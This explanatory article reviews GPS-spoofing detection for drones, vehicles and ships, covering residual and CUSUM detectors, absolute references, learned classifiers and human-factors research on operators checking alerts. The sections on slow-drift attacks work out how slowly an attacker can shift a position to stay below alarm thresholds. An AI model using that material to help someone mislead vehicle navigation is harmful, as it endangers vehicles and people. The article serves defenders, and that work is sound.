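Suppose that the errors follow a normal distribution and nobody is attacking. In two dimensions, the probability that the scaled value exceeds h is then e^(−h/2). Setting this to 1% gives

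h = −2 ln 0.01 ≈ 9.21

In the example, the alarm sounds when the GPS position is more than 9.1 metres from the prediction. This threshold easily catches a sudden jump of 50 metres, which has a scaled value of about 278. But testing once a second means 3,600 tests an hour, and 1% of them, about 36, will be false alarms. Few operators would keep taking such frequent alarms seriously.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms. Bhatti and Humphreys allowed their ship detector about one false alarm a month. With one test a second, that rate would require a threshold of about 29.5, and the alarm in the example would sound only beyond 16.3 metres. An attacker could then make a single false step nearly twice as large without triggering the alarm.

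In practice, the false-alarm rate may be higher than the formula predicts. Wang, Hong and Ban (2022) warn in *Infrastructure-enabled GPS Spoofing Detection and Correction* that sensor noise can cause many false alarms in this test. Drone errors are often not normally distributed, and Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) add in *Learning-based Detection of GPS Spoofing Attack for Quadrotors* that the threshold would need frequent adjustment as conditions change.

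### How a slow drift stays below the threshold

The residual test compares GPS readings with a prediction that earlier GPS readings have helped to correct, and changing the threshold does not remove this weakness. After each reading, the navigation filter moves its estimate towards the GPS position by some fraction K of the residual. A slow-drift attack exploits this correction, because each false reading pulls the next prediction in the direction of the drift.

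Suppose that the false position moves v metres each second. The residual grows until the filter's correction each second equals the attacker's movement:

K·r = v, so r = v/K

With K = 0.1 and a drift of 10 centimetres a second, the residual due to the attack settles at one metre. After ten minutes, the vehicle's estimated position is about 60 metres wrong, but the residual is still one metre. The test squares the residual and divides it by the expected variance of nine, so the attack contributes 0.11 towards a threshold of 9.21.

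Ordinary noise still triggers the alarm occasionally. In this example, the attack raises the average number of alarms in ten minutes from 6 to about 7.6, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. A filter that also used GPS to correct its velocity estimate would absorb even more of the drift and leave a smaller residual.

In *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (August 2026), Park and Yoo found the same weakness in simulated drones running the control software of ArduPilot, a widely used autopilot. They shifted the GPS positions of eight drones by 20 centimetres a second until the positions were about ten metres wrong. The autopilot's built-in alarm did not sound on any drone in 20 runs.

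Adding sensors does not necessarily prevent spoofing if the software combines all their readings into one estimate. Wang, Hong and Ban describe FusionRipper, an attack that other researchers designed to mislead driving software of this kind. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against production-grade systems such as Baidu's Apollo. The other sensors can expose the attack only if the false GPS position has not already corrupted the estimate that the detector uses for comparison.

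### Adding up residuals over time

A one-metre residual means little on its own, but a hundred consecutive residuals that average one metre in the same direction are hard to explain as noise. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, detector uses this pattern. For one direction, it updates a running total C after each reading:

Cₖ = max(0, Cₖ₋₁ + rₖ/σ − a)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the residual, and a is an allowance that stops ordinary noise from building up. The detector raises an alarm when C passes a chosen limit. Detecting a drift in the opposite direction requires a second total with the sign of r reversed.

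A plain average shows roughly how much time this takes. In the example, the standard deviation of one residual is three metres, and that of an average of n independent residuals is 3/√n metres. After 100 seconds it is 0.3 metres, so an average of one metre is 3.3 standard deviations from zero. At that level, the detector needs these times for different speeds of drift:

| Speed of drift | Residual due to the attack | Time to detection | False shift by then |
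|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm/s | 1 m | 100 seconds | 10 m |
| 5 cm/s | 0.5 m | 400 seconds | 20 m |
| 1 cm/s | 0.1 m | 2.8 hours | 100 m |

Halving the drift speed quadruples the time to detection, so the attacker gets twice as far before the alarm. On a short flight, the slowest drift would go undetected but do little harm. A ship on a long passage gives an attacker much more time.

The averages in the table also assume that errors are independent from one second to the next. Real errors can persist, for example when a vehicle stays near a building that reflects the signals, and averaging then removes less of the noise. To avoid extra false alarms, the designer must raise the limit and accept a longer delay. Wang, Hong and Ban note that CUSUM has two settings that are hard to choose, and that an attack can corrupt the prediction its residuals depend on. Their experiments showed this weakness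 against stealthy attacks.

Smoothing the autopilot's residuals over time helped detect attacks in Park and Yoo's simulation. Their detector, applied after the flights, caught all 20 attacks at each tested speed from 2 to 20 centimetres a second, including those that had not triggered the built-in alarm. In a separate set of slower attacks, it caught all ten at 1 centimetre a second but only one in ten at 0.5 and at 0.25. It also raised a false alarm in one of ten flights without an attack, so its results at the two slowest speeds were no better than chance.

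### Camera images, maps and other absolute references

An absolute reference determines a vehicle's position without using satellite signals. For example, software can match a drone's camera image to a map or satellite photographs. Each match gives a new position that doesn't build on earlier estimates, so a slow drift in GPS should eventually become obvious.

Park and Yoo show why a swarm needs such a reference. Some swarm detectors compare the drones' reported positions with the distances that the drones measure between one another by radio. If an attacker adds the same offset b to the reported positions of drones i and j, the difference between them does not change:

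(zᵢ + b) − (zⱼ + b) = zᵢ − zⱼ

The reported distances still match the measured ones, however far the whole swarm has moved. The researchers reproduced one published detector of this type, and it flagged only 1 of 60 attacks (1.7%), which is below the 5% false-alarm rate they had set.

More drones of the same kind would not help, but one absolute reference is enough to reveal a common shift. Such a reference may itself drift slowly, at a rate of up to γ. Over a flight of length T, this alone can open a gap of γT between the reference and GPS, so the alarm threshold must be at least that large. If an attack of speed v begins at time tₛ and the reference happens to drift in the same direction, the gap at the end is only v(T − tₛ) − γT. For this to exceed the threshold, the attack must be faster than

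v* = 2γ / (1 − tₛ/T)

In the simulations, the attack began a quarter of the way through the flight, so the predicted limit was about 2.67γ. The measured limit was 2.66γ plus 1.3 centimetres a second, which Park and Yoo attribute to noise in the reference. If the reference drifts by 1 centimetre a second (γ = 1), an attacker can move the swarm at almost 4 centimetres a second without triggering an alarm, or about 2.4 metres over the remaining 60 seconds of the flight.

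The formula applies to this type of detector and to attacks of constant speed. In one simulation, varying the speed increased the time to detection from 5.9 to 33.4 seconds. In another, using several independent references lowered the limit from 10 to 6 centimetres a second.

Park and Yoo propose three kinds of absolute reference: matching camera images or terrain to known features, fixed radio beacons, and a separately authenticated navigation source whose signals the attacker does not control. Only some of the drones need one. With references on four of eight drones, the software located the other four with a median error of 0.39 metres while GPS was off by 10.1 metres. A drone that stops using GPS after an alarm still needs another way to find its position.

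Camera matching requires a camera, a map of recognisable features and enough computing power to compare them. In the simulation, a downward-facing camera located itself from five coloured landmarks with an error of about 6 centimetres. Beyond about four metres, the error rose sharply as the landmarks left the camera's view. The method therefore provides no protection over open sea or above cloud. It can also fail if the attacker falsifies the camera feed or the landmarks. When Park and Yoo simulated attacks on a quarter of the references, the software still recovered positions to within 0.31 metres, but the error grew to 2.27 metres when half were compromised.

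For cars, Wang, Hong and Ban propose roadside units that broadcast location information over a secure link. Vehicles would need less extra equipment, but somebody would have to install and protect the units. Between units, a car would predict its position from the last unit it passed, and the prediction would become less accurate with distance.

### Learned classifiers

The methods described so far use rules written by engineers. A learned classifier instead finds patterns in recorded data, which may include signal strength, residuals, speed and steering. It can combine weak clues that a single threshold would miss, but it needs large amounts of suitable data and may require too much computation for a small vehicle to run in real time.

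Some classifiers learn from recordings labelled as normal or under attack. They work well if future attacks resemble those in the recordings, but Wang, Hong and Ban warn that they may miss new types. Others learn only what normal operation looks like and flag anything unusual. These need no examples of attacks, but they can mistake unusual weather or driving for an attack, and they often cannot identify which sensor is at fault. Both kinds can miss a sufficiently slow drift, because the data may look normal throughout.

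### Performance in published evaluations

The detector that Mohammadi and colleagues tested in October 2025 has some of the best published figures. It uses a neural network to predict a car's movement from its speed and heading, then compares the prediction with GPS. The researchers added simulated attacks to Honda Research Institute recordings of real drives around San Francisco. For gradual attacks, they shifted the position by 1.41 metres in each of 101 steps, or about 141 metres in total. Each step was below the system's fixed threshold of 1.79 metres, so the detector also used a second threshold that adapted to recent errors.

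Across 25 gradual attacks, the detector had a reported detection rate of 100% and a specificity, the share of clean readings correctly accepted, of 99.18%. It computes displacement ten times a second, so the implied false-alarm rate of 0.82% would mean about 295 flagged readings an hour, although many would probably occur in clusters. The figures also contain an error, since accuracy is a weighted average of the detection rate and the specificity, yet the reported accuracy of 98.38% is lower than both.

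The attacks may not have been very slow either. If each step lasted a tenth of a second, the interval between the detector's readings, the false position moved at about 14 metres a second, more than a hundred times as fast as the 10-centimetre drift in the earlier example. The network was trained only on clean driving, so it had seen no attacks before the test. However, the researchers appear to have set the fixed thresholds using the same drives to which they added the attacks, which probably made false alarms look rarer than they would be on a new road. They don't report how long detection took.

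Wang, Yang and colleagues compared several methods of detecting attacks on quadrotors from the residuals of a navigation filter. They modelled all eight combinations of two vehicles, two kinds of noise and two kinds of attack. Their own detector, a transformer (a type of neural network suited to sequences), caught 93 to 97% of attacked readings, compared with 58 to 76% for CUSUM. Between 89 and 92% of its alarms were correct, compared with 69 to 75% for CUSUM.

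This is good evidence that a learned detector can find patterns that a standard CUSUM test misses in the same data. It is much weaker evidence of how often the detector would raise false alarms in service, because the share of alarms that are correct depends on how common attacks are in the test data. If attacks are rarer in service, a larger share of the alarms will be false. The researchers report neither a false-alarm rate nor a detection delay, and they do not explain how closely the test attacks resembled the training attacks.

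Park and Yoo's results are more useful for slow drifts, because they tested several speeds and reported where detection failed. But they estimated their smoothing detector's false-alarm rate from ten flights, and one false alarm in ten flights is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to over 40%. They also did not transmit radio signals or fly physical drones.

Tests with real spoofing signals are rarer. In *GPS-IDS*, Abrar, Yousseef and colleagues (2024) spoofed an actual autonomous vehicle and compared its movements with a model of normal driving. Their detector achieved an F1 score of up to 94.4% in this test and 97.1% on simulated city traffic. The F1 score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The detector also improved detection time by 56.5% compared with an existing one that checked GPS against inertial sensors. A slightly lower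 score against transmitted signals than in simulation is to be expected, but the vehicles and routes also differed, so the gap may have other causes.

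## Checking a vehicle that a detector has flagged

A detector that raises many false alarms is still useful if somebody can tell them from real attacks. The operator of a drone with a camera can try to do this by geolocation, which means comparing the live picture with the map at the drone's reported position. If the two don't match, the operator can send the drone home.

Few researchers have measured how well people check a flagged vehicle. In 2025, Durieux and colleagues still described the human side of GPS spoofing as a significant gap in the literature. The main evidence on drone operators comes from *Human augmentation of UAV cyber-attack detection* (Zhu, Elfar and colleagues, 2018), a Duke University study that tested people who had never done the task before.

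### The Duke experiment

The 36 participants were aged 19 to 34. After a self-paced tutorial and 18 minutes of practice, each supervised simulated drones in two 18-minute sessions, one with three drones and one with six. The researchers varied which session came first.

Besides looking for attacks, participants had to steer the drones around hazard areas that appeared and disappeared at random. Whenever a drone reached a target, they also had to count the road intersections in its camera view. This task stood in for the information-gathering that is normally the purpose of such a mission.

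In each simulated attack, a drone turned 30 to 60 degrees off its course while the map showed a false position. An alert appeared 10 to 20 seconds later, as if from an outside detector. The participant could then open that drone's camera view, compare it with the map and decide whether the alert was real. They had until the drone left the map or the session ended.

Each participant received 15 alerts over the two sessions: nine in the session with six drones and six in the session with three drones. Eight alerts were real and seven were false. Participants did not know the schedule.

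### How often participants were right

Participants recognised 78% of the real attacks and dismissed 84% of the false alerts:

| | Participant judged it an attack | Participant judged it a false alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Real attack** | 78% (hit) | 22% (miss) |
| **False alert** | 16% (false alarm) | 84% (correct rejection) |

Zhu and colleagues swap the usual names of the two errors. They call the 22% a type one error, or false positive, and the 16% a type two error, or false negative. By the normal convention, a false positive is a report of an attack that isn't there, so the false positive rate was 16% and the false negative rate was 22%. The paper describes each error beside its percentage, so it is clear which error each figure measures.

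Overall, participants were right about 81% of the time. Treating every alert as real would have been right 53% of the time, so the check added a good deal of information. If every participant answered every alert, they made 288 decisions about real attacks and 252 about false alerts. On that assumption, about 85% of the alerts they acted on were real, but so were about 23% of those they dismissed, so it was not safe to ignore a dismissed alert.

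Participants made no mistakes in 23 of the 72 sessions. In another 24 they scored above 80% but below 100%, which means exactly one mistake, because each session had only six or nine alerts. In the remaining 25 sessions, just over a third, they made at least two. Accuracy did not differ significantly between sessions with three drones and those with six.

Twelve of the 36 participants, or 33%, lost at least one drone to an attacker in 36 minutes of supervision. Zhu and colleagues give the figure as 17% in both the paper and its abstract, apparently because they divided by the 72 sessions instead. They also describe the gaming experience of seven people who lost drones and of "the other 5", which confirms that the 12 were people.

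Even the corrected figure omits some failures. Participants missed about 63 real attacks in total, and a drone still on the map when the session ended presumably did not count as lost.

### Sensitivity and bias

The hit rate depends on how well people can tell a real attack from a false alert and how willing they are to report an attack. Signal detection theory provides a separate measure of each, and *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard formulas.

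The theory assumes that each check gives the operator a weaker or stronger impression that the camera and the map disagree. Impressions are stronger on average when there is a real attack, but they overlap with those from cases without one, because some places are harder to compare than others and attention fluctuates. The operator reports an attack whenever the impression exceeds a personal cut-off, called the criterion.

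Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impression from a real attack and the average impression from a false alert, measured in standard deviations. A value of zero means that the operator cannot tell them apart. Bias, written c, is the distance of the criterion from the midpoint between those averages. A positive value means that the operator leans towards "not attacked", and a negative value means a lean towards "attacked". The formulas are

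d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where H is the hit rate and F the false alarm rate. The function z converts a proportion into the point on a standard normal curve that has that proportion to its left, so z(0.5) is zero. For the Duke participants, z(0.78) is 0.772 and z(0.16) is −0.994, which gives

d′ = 0.772 + 0.994 ≈ 1.77

c = −½ (0.772 − 0.994) ≈ 0.11

A sensitivity of 1.77 is well above guessing but far from perfect. If participants had seen an attacked drone and an unaffected one side by side, the theory predicts they would have picked the attacked one about 89% of the time. The slight bias towards "not attacked" could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.23 even if all 540 decisions were independent.

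The practical use of d′ is to estimate what would happen if the same people became more or less cautious. With sensitivity fixed at 1.77, changing the criterion would have these effects:

| Criterion | Real attacks recognised | False alerts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Very reluctant to report an attack | 29% | 1% |
| As observed | 78% | 16% |
| No bias | 81% | 19% |
| Very ready to report an attack | 95% | 45% |

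Operators told to miss no more than one attack in twenty would also recall nearly half of the drones with false alerts. They could recall fewer of these drones without missing more attacks only by getting better at telling real attacks from false alerts, for example with a clearer picture or more distinctive ground below.

These predictions assume that the impressions follow two normal distributions with the same spread. Yes-or-no answers are not enough to test that, and Stanislaw and Todorov consider the assumption of equal spread particularly suspect. They also advise against combining people's answers unless those people have similar sensitivity and bias, which the Duke participants probably did not have. If everyone had an 81% chance of being right on every alert, about 15 sessions would have been free of mistakes, but 23 were. The value of 1.77 is therefore a rough description of the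 group, and some participants were probably much better than others.

### Conditions that made the check easier

Every attack in the experiment came with an alert that identified the drone, so participants never had to notice an attack unprompted. Zhu and colleagues explicitly set aside people's known tendencies to overlook visual changes and to lose attention over time. The 78% is therefore a hit rate among attacks that a detector has already caught, and it can't be applied to attacks that detectors miss.

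About half the alerts were real, so participants had good reason to take each one seriously. When attacks are rare, most alerts may be false, and operators could respond to them differently.

The camera feed was also trustworthy. According to Duke University's description, the simulator can add noise to the video and delay its transmission. Both would make a comparison harder, but the 2018 paper does not report testing either.

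The size of the deviations matters most for the slow-drift attacks that defeat many detectors. Zhu and colleagues cite research that puts the smallest difference in direction people can see at about 1.8 degrees on average, and they deliberately made the drones turn by far more than that. If a drone flies at speed v in a direction θ degrees away from the one on the map, the gap between its true and displayed positions grows each second by

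2v sin(θ/2)

For a drone flying at 10 metres a second, a 30-degree turn widens the gap between its true and displayed positions by about 5 metres a second, and a 60-degree turn by 10. By the time the alert appeared, such a drone would have been between 50 and 200 metres from its displayed position. A sideways drift of 10 centimetres a second would change the same drone's direction by only about 0.6 degrees. Operators would be unlikely to see that in the movement of the ground, and would have to wait until the drone was far enough from its displayed position for the scenery to look wrong.

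The researchers chose to use large turns, since Duke University's simulator can also produce stealthy attacks. *Security-Aware Synthesis Using Delayed-Action Games* (Elfar, Wang and Pajic, 2019) presents a related model of scheduled checks, in which automated methods deal with aggressive attacks and the operator deals with stealthy ones. The experiment with large turns provides little evidence about how well operators would perform in that role.

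The participants were untrained, and the researchers expect that teaching people where to look would improve the results. Participants with more video game experience were better at detection, a statistically significant association across the whole group (p = 0.039). This could reflect practice at similar tasks, or people with good visual skills may play more games. The two participants who played daily made no mistakes and lost no drones, but two people are too few to support a conclusion about daily players.

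### Slow decisions and wrong ones

Participants who spent longer on their decisions tended to get fewer right. The correlation between time and accuracy was −0.375, so time accounted for about 14% of the variation in accuracy. Zhu and colleagues suggest that early detection is better and that guidance on where to look could make operators faster and more accurate.

This result is surprising at first, because the longer an attacked drone flew in the wrong direction, the less its surroundings should have resembled the map, so waiting should have helped. The most likely explanation is that harder decisions took longer and led to more mistakes. People can recognise an obvious mismatch quickly, but somebody who is still comparing two pictures after a minute probably has poor evidence. Less able participants may also have been slower throughout. The correlation appears to compare whole sessions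 rather than individual decisions, so it cannot separate these explanations.

A small follow-up test by Elfar and colleagues suggests that operators should not hurry. They showed people pictures of a target location and two other places to which an attacker might have diverted the drone. The first place was reachable only if the drone took the shortest route, and the second only if it took a route that the software had chosen to make checks easier. People had to say which place was less likely to be confused with the target. Those with enough time tended to choose the second place, as the researchers had hoped. Those under tight time limits showed no significant preference, and said afterwards that they had mostly picked the upper picture because they had no time to inspect the lower one.

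If an operator takes unusually long to dismiss an alert, the delay may still be a useful warning. A second check would then be sensible, perhaps after the drone has flown over more distinctive ground.

In this experiment, the mission task of counting intersections may also have drawn attention away from the security alerts. Participants who spent more time counting identified fewer alerts correctly, with a correlation of −0.275. Time spent on alerts had no measurable relation to counting accuracy.

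### Roads, terrain and landmarks

Participants compared road patterns, including unusual junctions. They also compared terrain, mostly the boundary between land and sea, where the picture changes abruptly, and landmarks, which were buildings with distinctive shapes and contrasting colours. They could check whether the right feature was in view, or whether the drone was moving past it in the right direction.

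The 2018 paper gives success rates for each kind, while Elfar and colleagues give error rates from the same research a year later. Converting the first set into errors shows a small disagreement about roads:

| Feature compared | Share of attempts | Errors, 2018 paper | Errors, 2019 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road patterns | 59.3% | 13.9% | 15.0% |
| Terrain | 23.7% | 20.4% | 20.4% |
| Landmarks | 17.0% | 19.3% | 19.3% |

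Neither paper explains the difference. The percentages are also based on 641 attempts at geolocation, although 36 people with 15 alerts each would have faced only 540 alerts. Some alerts must have led to more than one attempt, so the error rates per attempt are not quite comparable with the 22% and 16% per alert.

Roads had the lowest error rate in both versions. They made up 45.5% of the features participants used when they missed a real attack, and slightly over 60% when they judged an alert correctly. Roads are therefore a sensible place to start a check, but the evidence that using them improves decisions is weak. With the 2019 figures, chance alone would produce a gap this large between roads and the other features about one time in ten. Participants also chose which features to look at, so they may have used roads when the comparison was easy anyway, and the coastline or buildings when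 no useful road was in view.

The map had about as many distinctive buildings as distinctive road patterns, so its contents alone do not explain the participants' preference for roads. Zhu and colleagues suspect that roads are easier to see than buildings and quicker to check than a coastline, which the drone may have to fly some way to cross. Participants could also redirect a flagged drone towards a place where they could tell whether it was being spoofed. The places where they added waypoints or changed targets during checks cluster around certain landmarks. But most of these changes were in the lower left of the map, which also had more mission targets, so some were probably part of the ordinary mission.

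Zhu and colleagues (2019) analysed the order of participants' actions using hidden Markov models, which estimate the unseen stages behind a sequence of actions and the probability of moving from one stage to another. They found two dominant strategies for detecting attacks, with no significant difference in accuracy between them. Designers therefore have no clear reason yet to make every operator follow the same routine.

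The sample of 36 people was probably large enough to find the common strategies. Zhu's later dissertation, *Development and Comparison of Operator Strategy Models* (2021), found that 30 recorded sequences were enough to represent the players in a large video game dataset. Showing that two strategies are equally accurate would take many more people, because a sample of 36 could easily miss a modest difference.

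### Predicting when a check will succeed

Elfar and colleagues chose where checks should take place using a model that relies on the same three kinds of feature. They labelled each location by its terrain, roads and landmarks. They also measured how closely two locations' road patterns matched by sliding one image over the other and recording the best fit from 0 to 1.

The researchers used this information to train a set of decision trees to predict people's ratings of how similar two places looked. The software averages the trees' predictions, and the result was typically off by about 0.64 points on a five-point scale. That is accurate enough to separate places that look alike from places that plainly differ, but not to rank many cases in between.

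The ratings are also an indirect measure of the operator's task, because survey respondents compare two still pictures, have no other drones to supervise and cannot watch the ground move. The model does not account for the operator's skill or current workload, so it would give a novice and an expert the same chance of success at the same location.

The model is probably too optimistic about repeated checks, because it assumes that an operator who has failed once is as likely to succeed on the next attempt as on the first. If the chance of success were 80% each time, three attempts would include at least one success 99.2% of the time. But an operator who has mistaken one junction for another will probably make the same mistake on looking again. A second check is more likely to help if the drone has moved on to different ground, or if somebody else looks at the picture.

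## Noticing an attack when no alarm sounds

The Duke participants always had an alert that told them which drone to check. Without one, an operator must notice the mismatch unprompted, perhaps hours into a quiet shift. Psychologists have identified four reasons why people fail at this kind of watching, and these call for different remedies.

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | How it might affect a drone operator |
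|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decline | People detect fewer signals the longer they keep watch | The operator overlooks a mismatch after an hour that would have been obvious in the first ten minutes |
| Complacency | People check automation less when it behaves consistently and other tasks need attention | The operator stops comparing the map with the camera because the two have always matched |
| Change blindness | People fail to see a change if something interrupts their view of it | A drone's icon jumps while the operator is looking at another screen |
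| Rare-target effect | People miss a larger share of targets when few are present | The operator accepts a false position after hundreds of true ones |

### The decline of vigilance

During the Second World War, British radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay looking for German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but the longer they watched, the more echoes they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his clock test of 1948, people watched a pointer move round a dial in steps and had to report every double step. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* says the pointer made about 12 double steps per half-hour, and a session usually lasted two hours.

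*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter of *Workload Transition*, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and then declined more slowly. Many later experiments confirmed the pattern. The decline is typically complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15 minutes.

Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, as Klein and Feltmate (2025) note in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research. Telling operators to concentrate is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

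Researchers still disagree about whether people lose sensitivity during a watch or adopt a stricter criterion for reporting what they see. Studies in the 1960s and 1970s mostly found a stricter criterion. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found a loss of sensitivity in the vast majority of them, but later researchers have challenged that result, partly because people in these tests raise so few false alarms. Klein and Feltmate add a third possibility, that people stop attending for a while. Encouraging operators to report faint mismatches might help if they saw one but applied a strict criterion, but not if they were daydreaming and missed it.

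The clock test may exaggerate the problem for spoofing, because its signal, a double step, is over in a moment. The British psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded from the research available to him that detections do not decline if the signal stays in view. Spoofing often creates a lasting mismatch. A drone that is 200 metres from its displayed position will usually still be in the wrong place a minute later. Loss of vigilance might therefore delay recognition without preventing it.

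The effect of a more complicated display is hard to predict. In one experiment with three displays, performance declined from the first signal. In others, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed signals throughout. An operator supervising many vehicles could therefore perform badly the whole time without getting worse.

### Complacency towards reliable automation

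Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, measured how well people supervise software that is usually right. In a simple flight simulation, 24 adults steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored four gauges and corrected faults. Of the 16 faults in every ten minutes, the software caught either 14 (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%), and the participants knew they had to catch the rest.

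The software's reliability stayed constant for one group and alternated between two levels every ten minutes for the other. After 40 minutes, the second group was catching more than 80% of the faults that the software missed. The first group's detection rate stayed low. In the last 20 minutes the researchers switched off the software's fault detection, and the first group improved but still did not catch up.

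People whose software consistently missed 7 faults out of 16 were not significantly more watchful than those whose software consistently missed 2. Consistency seems to have made people complacent, even when the software performed poorly. Satellite navigation is far more consistent than either version, but the experiment did not test reliability close to 100%, so it can't show how watchful a navigation operator would be.

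In a follow-up paper, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people did the same kind of work, and constant reliability became a disadvantage after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was the only task, however, people detected failures very efficiently whatever the pattern of reliability. This kind of complacency therefore depends mainly on how people divide their attention. Taking other work away from operators should reduce it, although Mackworth found that people miss more signals as a long watch with nothing else to do goes on.

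A more recent experiment tested whether people notice automation getting worse without warning, which is closer to what happens when a receiver is spoofed. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 60 people who used software to help them inspect phone screens for scratches. The software was right either 75% or 90% of the time at first, and its accuracy then stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points. Participants pressed a button when they thought it had become less reliable.

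After 100 screens, a fall of about 2.5 points gave an even chance of a report if the software had started at 75%. If it had started at 90%, the fall had to be about 4.6 points. That looks like complacency, but the statistical model also predicts how often a typical participant would report a decline at other sizes of loss:

| Fall in accuracy | Reports, software initially 75% accurate | Reports, software initially 90% accurate |
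|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

People who started with the better software were more reluctant to report a small decline, but much less likely to report one that had not happened. Overall, they were better at telling a small decline from no decline, probably because an increase from 10 errors per hundred to 15 stands out more than an increase from 25 to 30. High reliability could therefore help an operator recognise a visible navigation error, provided the operator is still looking for one.

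### Change blindness

A sudden change normally catches the eye because it looks like movement. Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, removed that cue by alternating two versions of a photograph with an 80-millisecond blank screen in between. The changes were large, such as an object disappearing, turning from blue to red or shifting position. Each of the ten participants searched 48 photographs.

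Without the blanks, people found the change in 0.9 seconds on average. With the blanks, they took 4.7 seconds if the change affected something that most people mentioned when describing the scene, and 10.9 seconds if it affected something nobody mentioned, even though those changes covered a larger area. In some photographs, people needed more than 50 seconds to find a change that was obvious once they had seen it.

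Participants found the change much faster when they were told beforehand which object would change, so the changes were visible to anyone who knew where to look. Participants also knew there would be a change. It repeated while they searched, and they almost always found it. The experiment therefore measured how long people took to find a change, not how often they miss one altogether.

An operator has fewer chances to notice a drone's icon jump across the map if it jumps only once, while they are watching another vehicle. When they look back, nothing is moving unusually, so they would have to remember where the icon was before. In a slow-drift attack, there is no sudden movement to notice, even for an operator who watches continuously. A trail of earlier positions on the map would make a jump visible afterwards. Comparing the map with the camera image also doesn't rely on memory, because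 both are available at the same time.

### The tendency to overlook rare targets

Unlike the decline of vigilance, which depends on how long somebody has been watching, the rare-target effect depends on how often targets appear. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for objects such as tools in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

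Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the test in 2007 with 20 young adults. Half of the participants could also press a key to reverse their previous answer. The false alarms in this table come from the people who could not:

| Pictures with a tool | Misses, no corrections | False alarms, no corrections | Misses, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
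| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 10% |

As tools became rarer, people missed more of them but raised fewer false alarms. Sensitivity (d′), calculated with the standard formula, is about 3.7 in all three rows, so people seem to have remained equally able to recognise a tool but become more reluctant to report one. This estimate is rough because each row had only four to seven false alarms.

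When participants could correct their answers, their miss rate for rare tools fell by two-thirds. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people often saw the tool but had already pressed the "absent" key out of habit. Participants took less than three seconds per picture, and a drone operator usually has longer, but the result still supports letting operators reopen a check they have just dismissed.

Signal detection theory shows why this reluctance can be a reasonable response to rarity. Suppose that a share p of an operator's checks involves a real attack. To be right as often as possible, the operator should report an attack only if the impression of a mismatch is stronger than

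x = d′/2 + ln[(1 − p)/p]/d′

where x is the distance from the average impression without an attack, in standard deviations. The Duke participants had a d′ of about 1.77. With p at 50%, the cut-off is 0.89, and the operator recognises 81% of attacks. With p at 1%, it rises to 3.48, and the operator recognises only about 4%.

That operator would still be right in 99% of checks, so an employer who judged operators by overall accuracy would reward them for missing attacks. To bring the hit rate back to 81%, the operator would have to treat a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

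The effect also occurs outside the laboratory. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it among radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, and describes it as difficult to reduce. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports an experiment in which expert readers missed 30% of cancers when these were as rare as in normal clinical work, but only 12% of the same cancers when they were common.

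Mitroff studied a game in which players searched for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Many operators probably encounter spoofing even less often than that.

Mind wandering may largely explain why people miss rare targets more often than common ones. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) analysed results from 60 people who searched for a coloured T among Ls. The T appeared in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, the software asked people whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in misses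 between rare and common targets.

If that is right, the rare-target effect and the decline of vigilance partly share a cause, and breaks might help with both. But the finding relies on people's own accounts of what they were thinking, and a target that appears in one display out of ten is not very rare.

### Student pilots and three silent attacks

These experiments used gauges, photographs and letters. Durieux and colleagues tested people with false navigation data and no alarm, in a flight simulator at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University in Florida. Thirty student pilots flew a simulated Cessna 172, a light aircraft, on three flights:

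- On a 15-minute flight from Naples to Fort Myers, false course, distance and time readings led towards the wrong airport.
- On a ten-minute approach to Tampa, a false heading led towards the left runway instead of the right, and the airspeed reading was too high. Bad weather hid the ground.
- On a five-minute flight that began with take-off from Daytona Beach, the airspeed reading dropped to zero.

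The pilots took 46.7 seconds on average to respond. The mean was 52.3 seconds for the seven beginners, 46.9 for the 14 intermediate pilots and 42.0 for the nine most advanced, who had commercial licences or instructor ratings. At 100 knots, an aircraft covers about 2.4 kilometres in 46.7 seconds.

Pilots were counted as responding if they reacted to something odd, even if they did not recognise spoofing. All 30 appeared to assume at first that a radio or navigation instrument had failed. The more experienced pilots were more likely to use the radio when unsure, which could help in a real attack even if the pilot is wrong about the cause.

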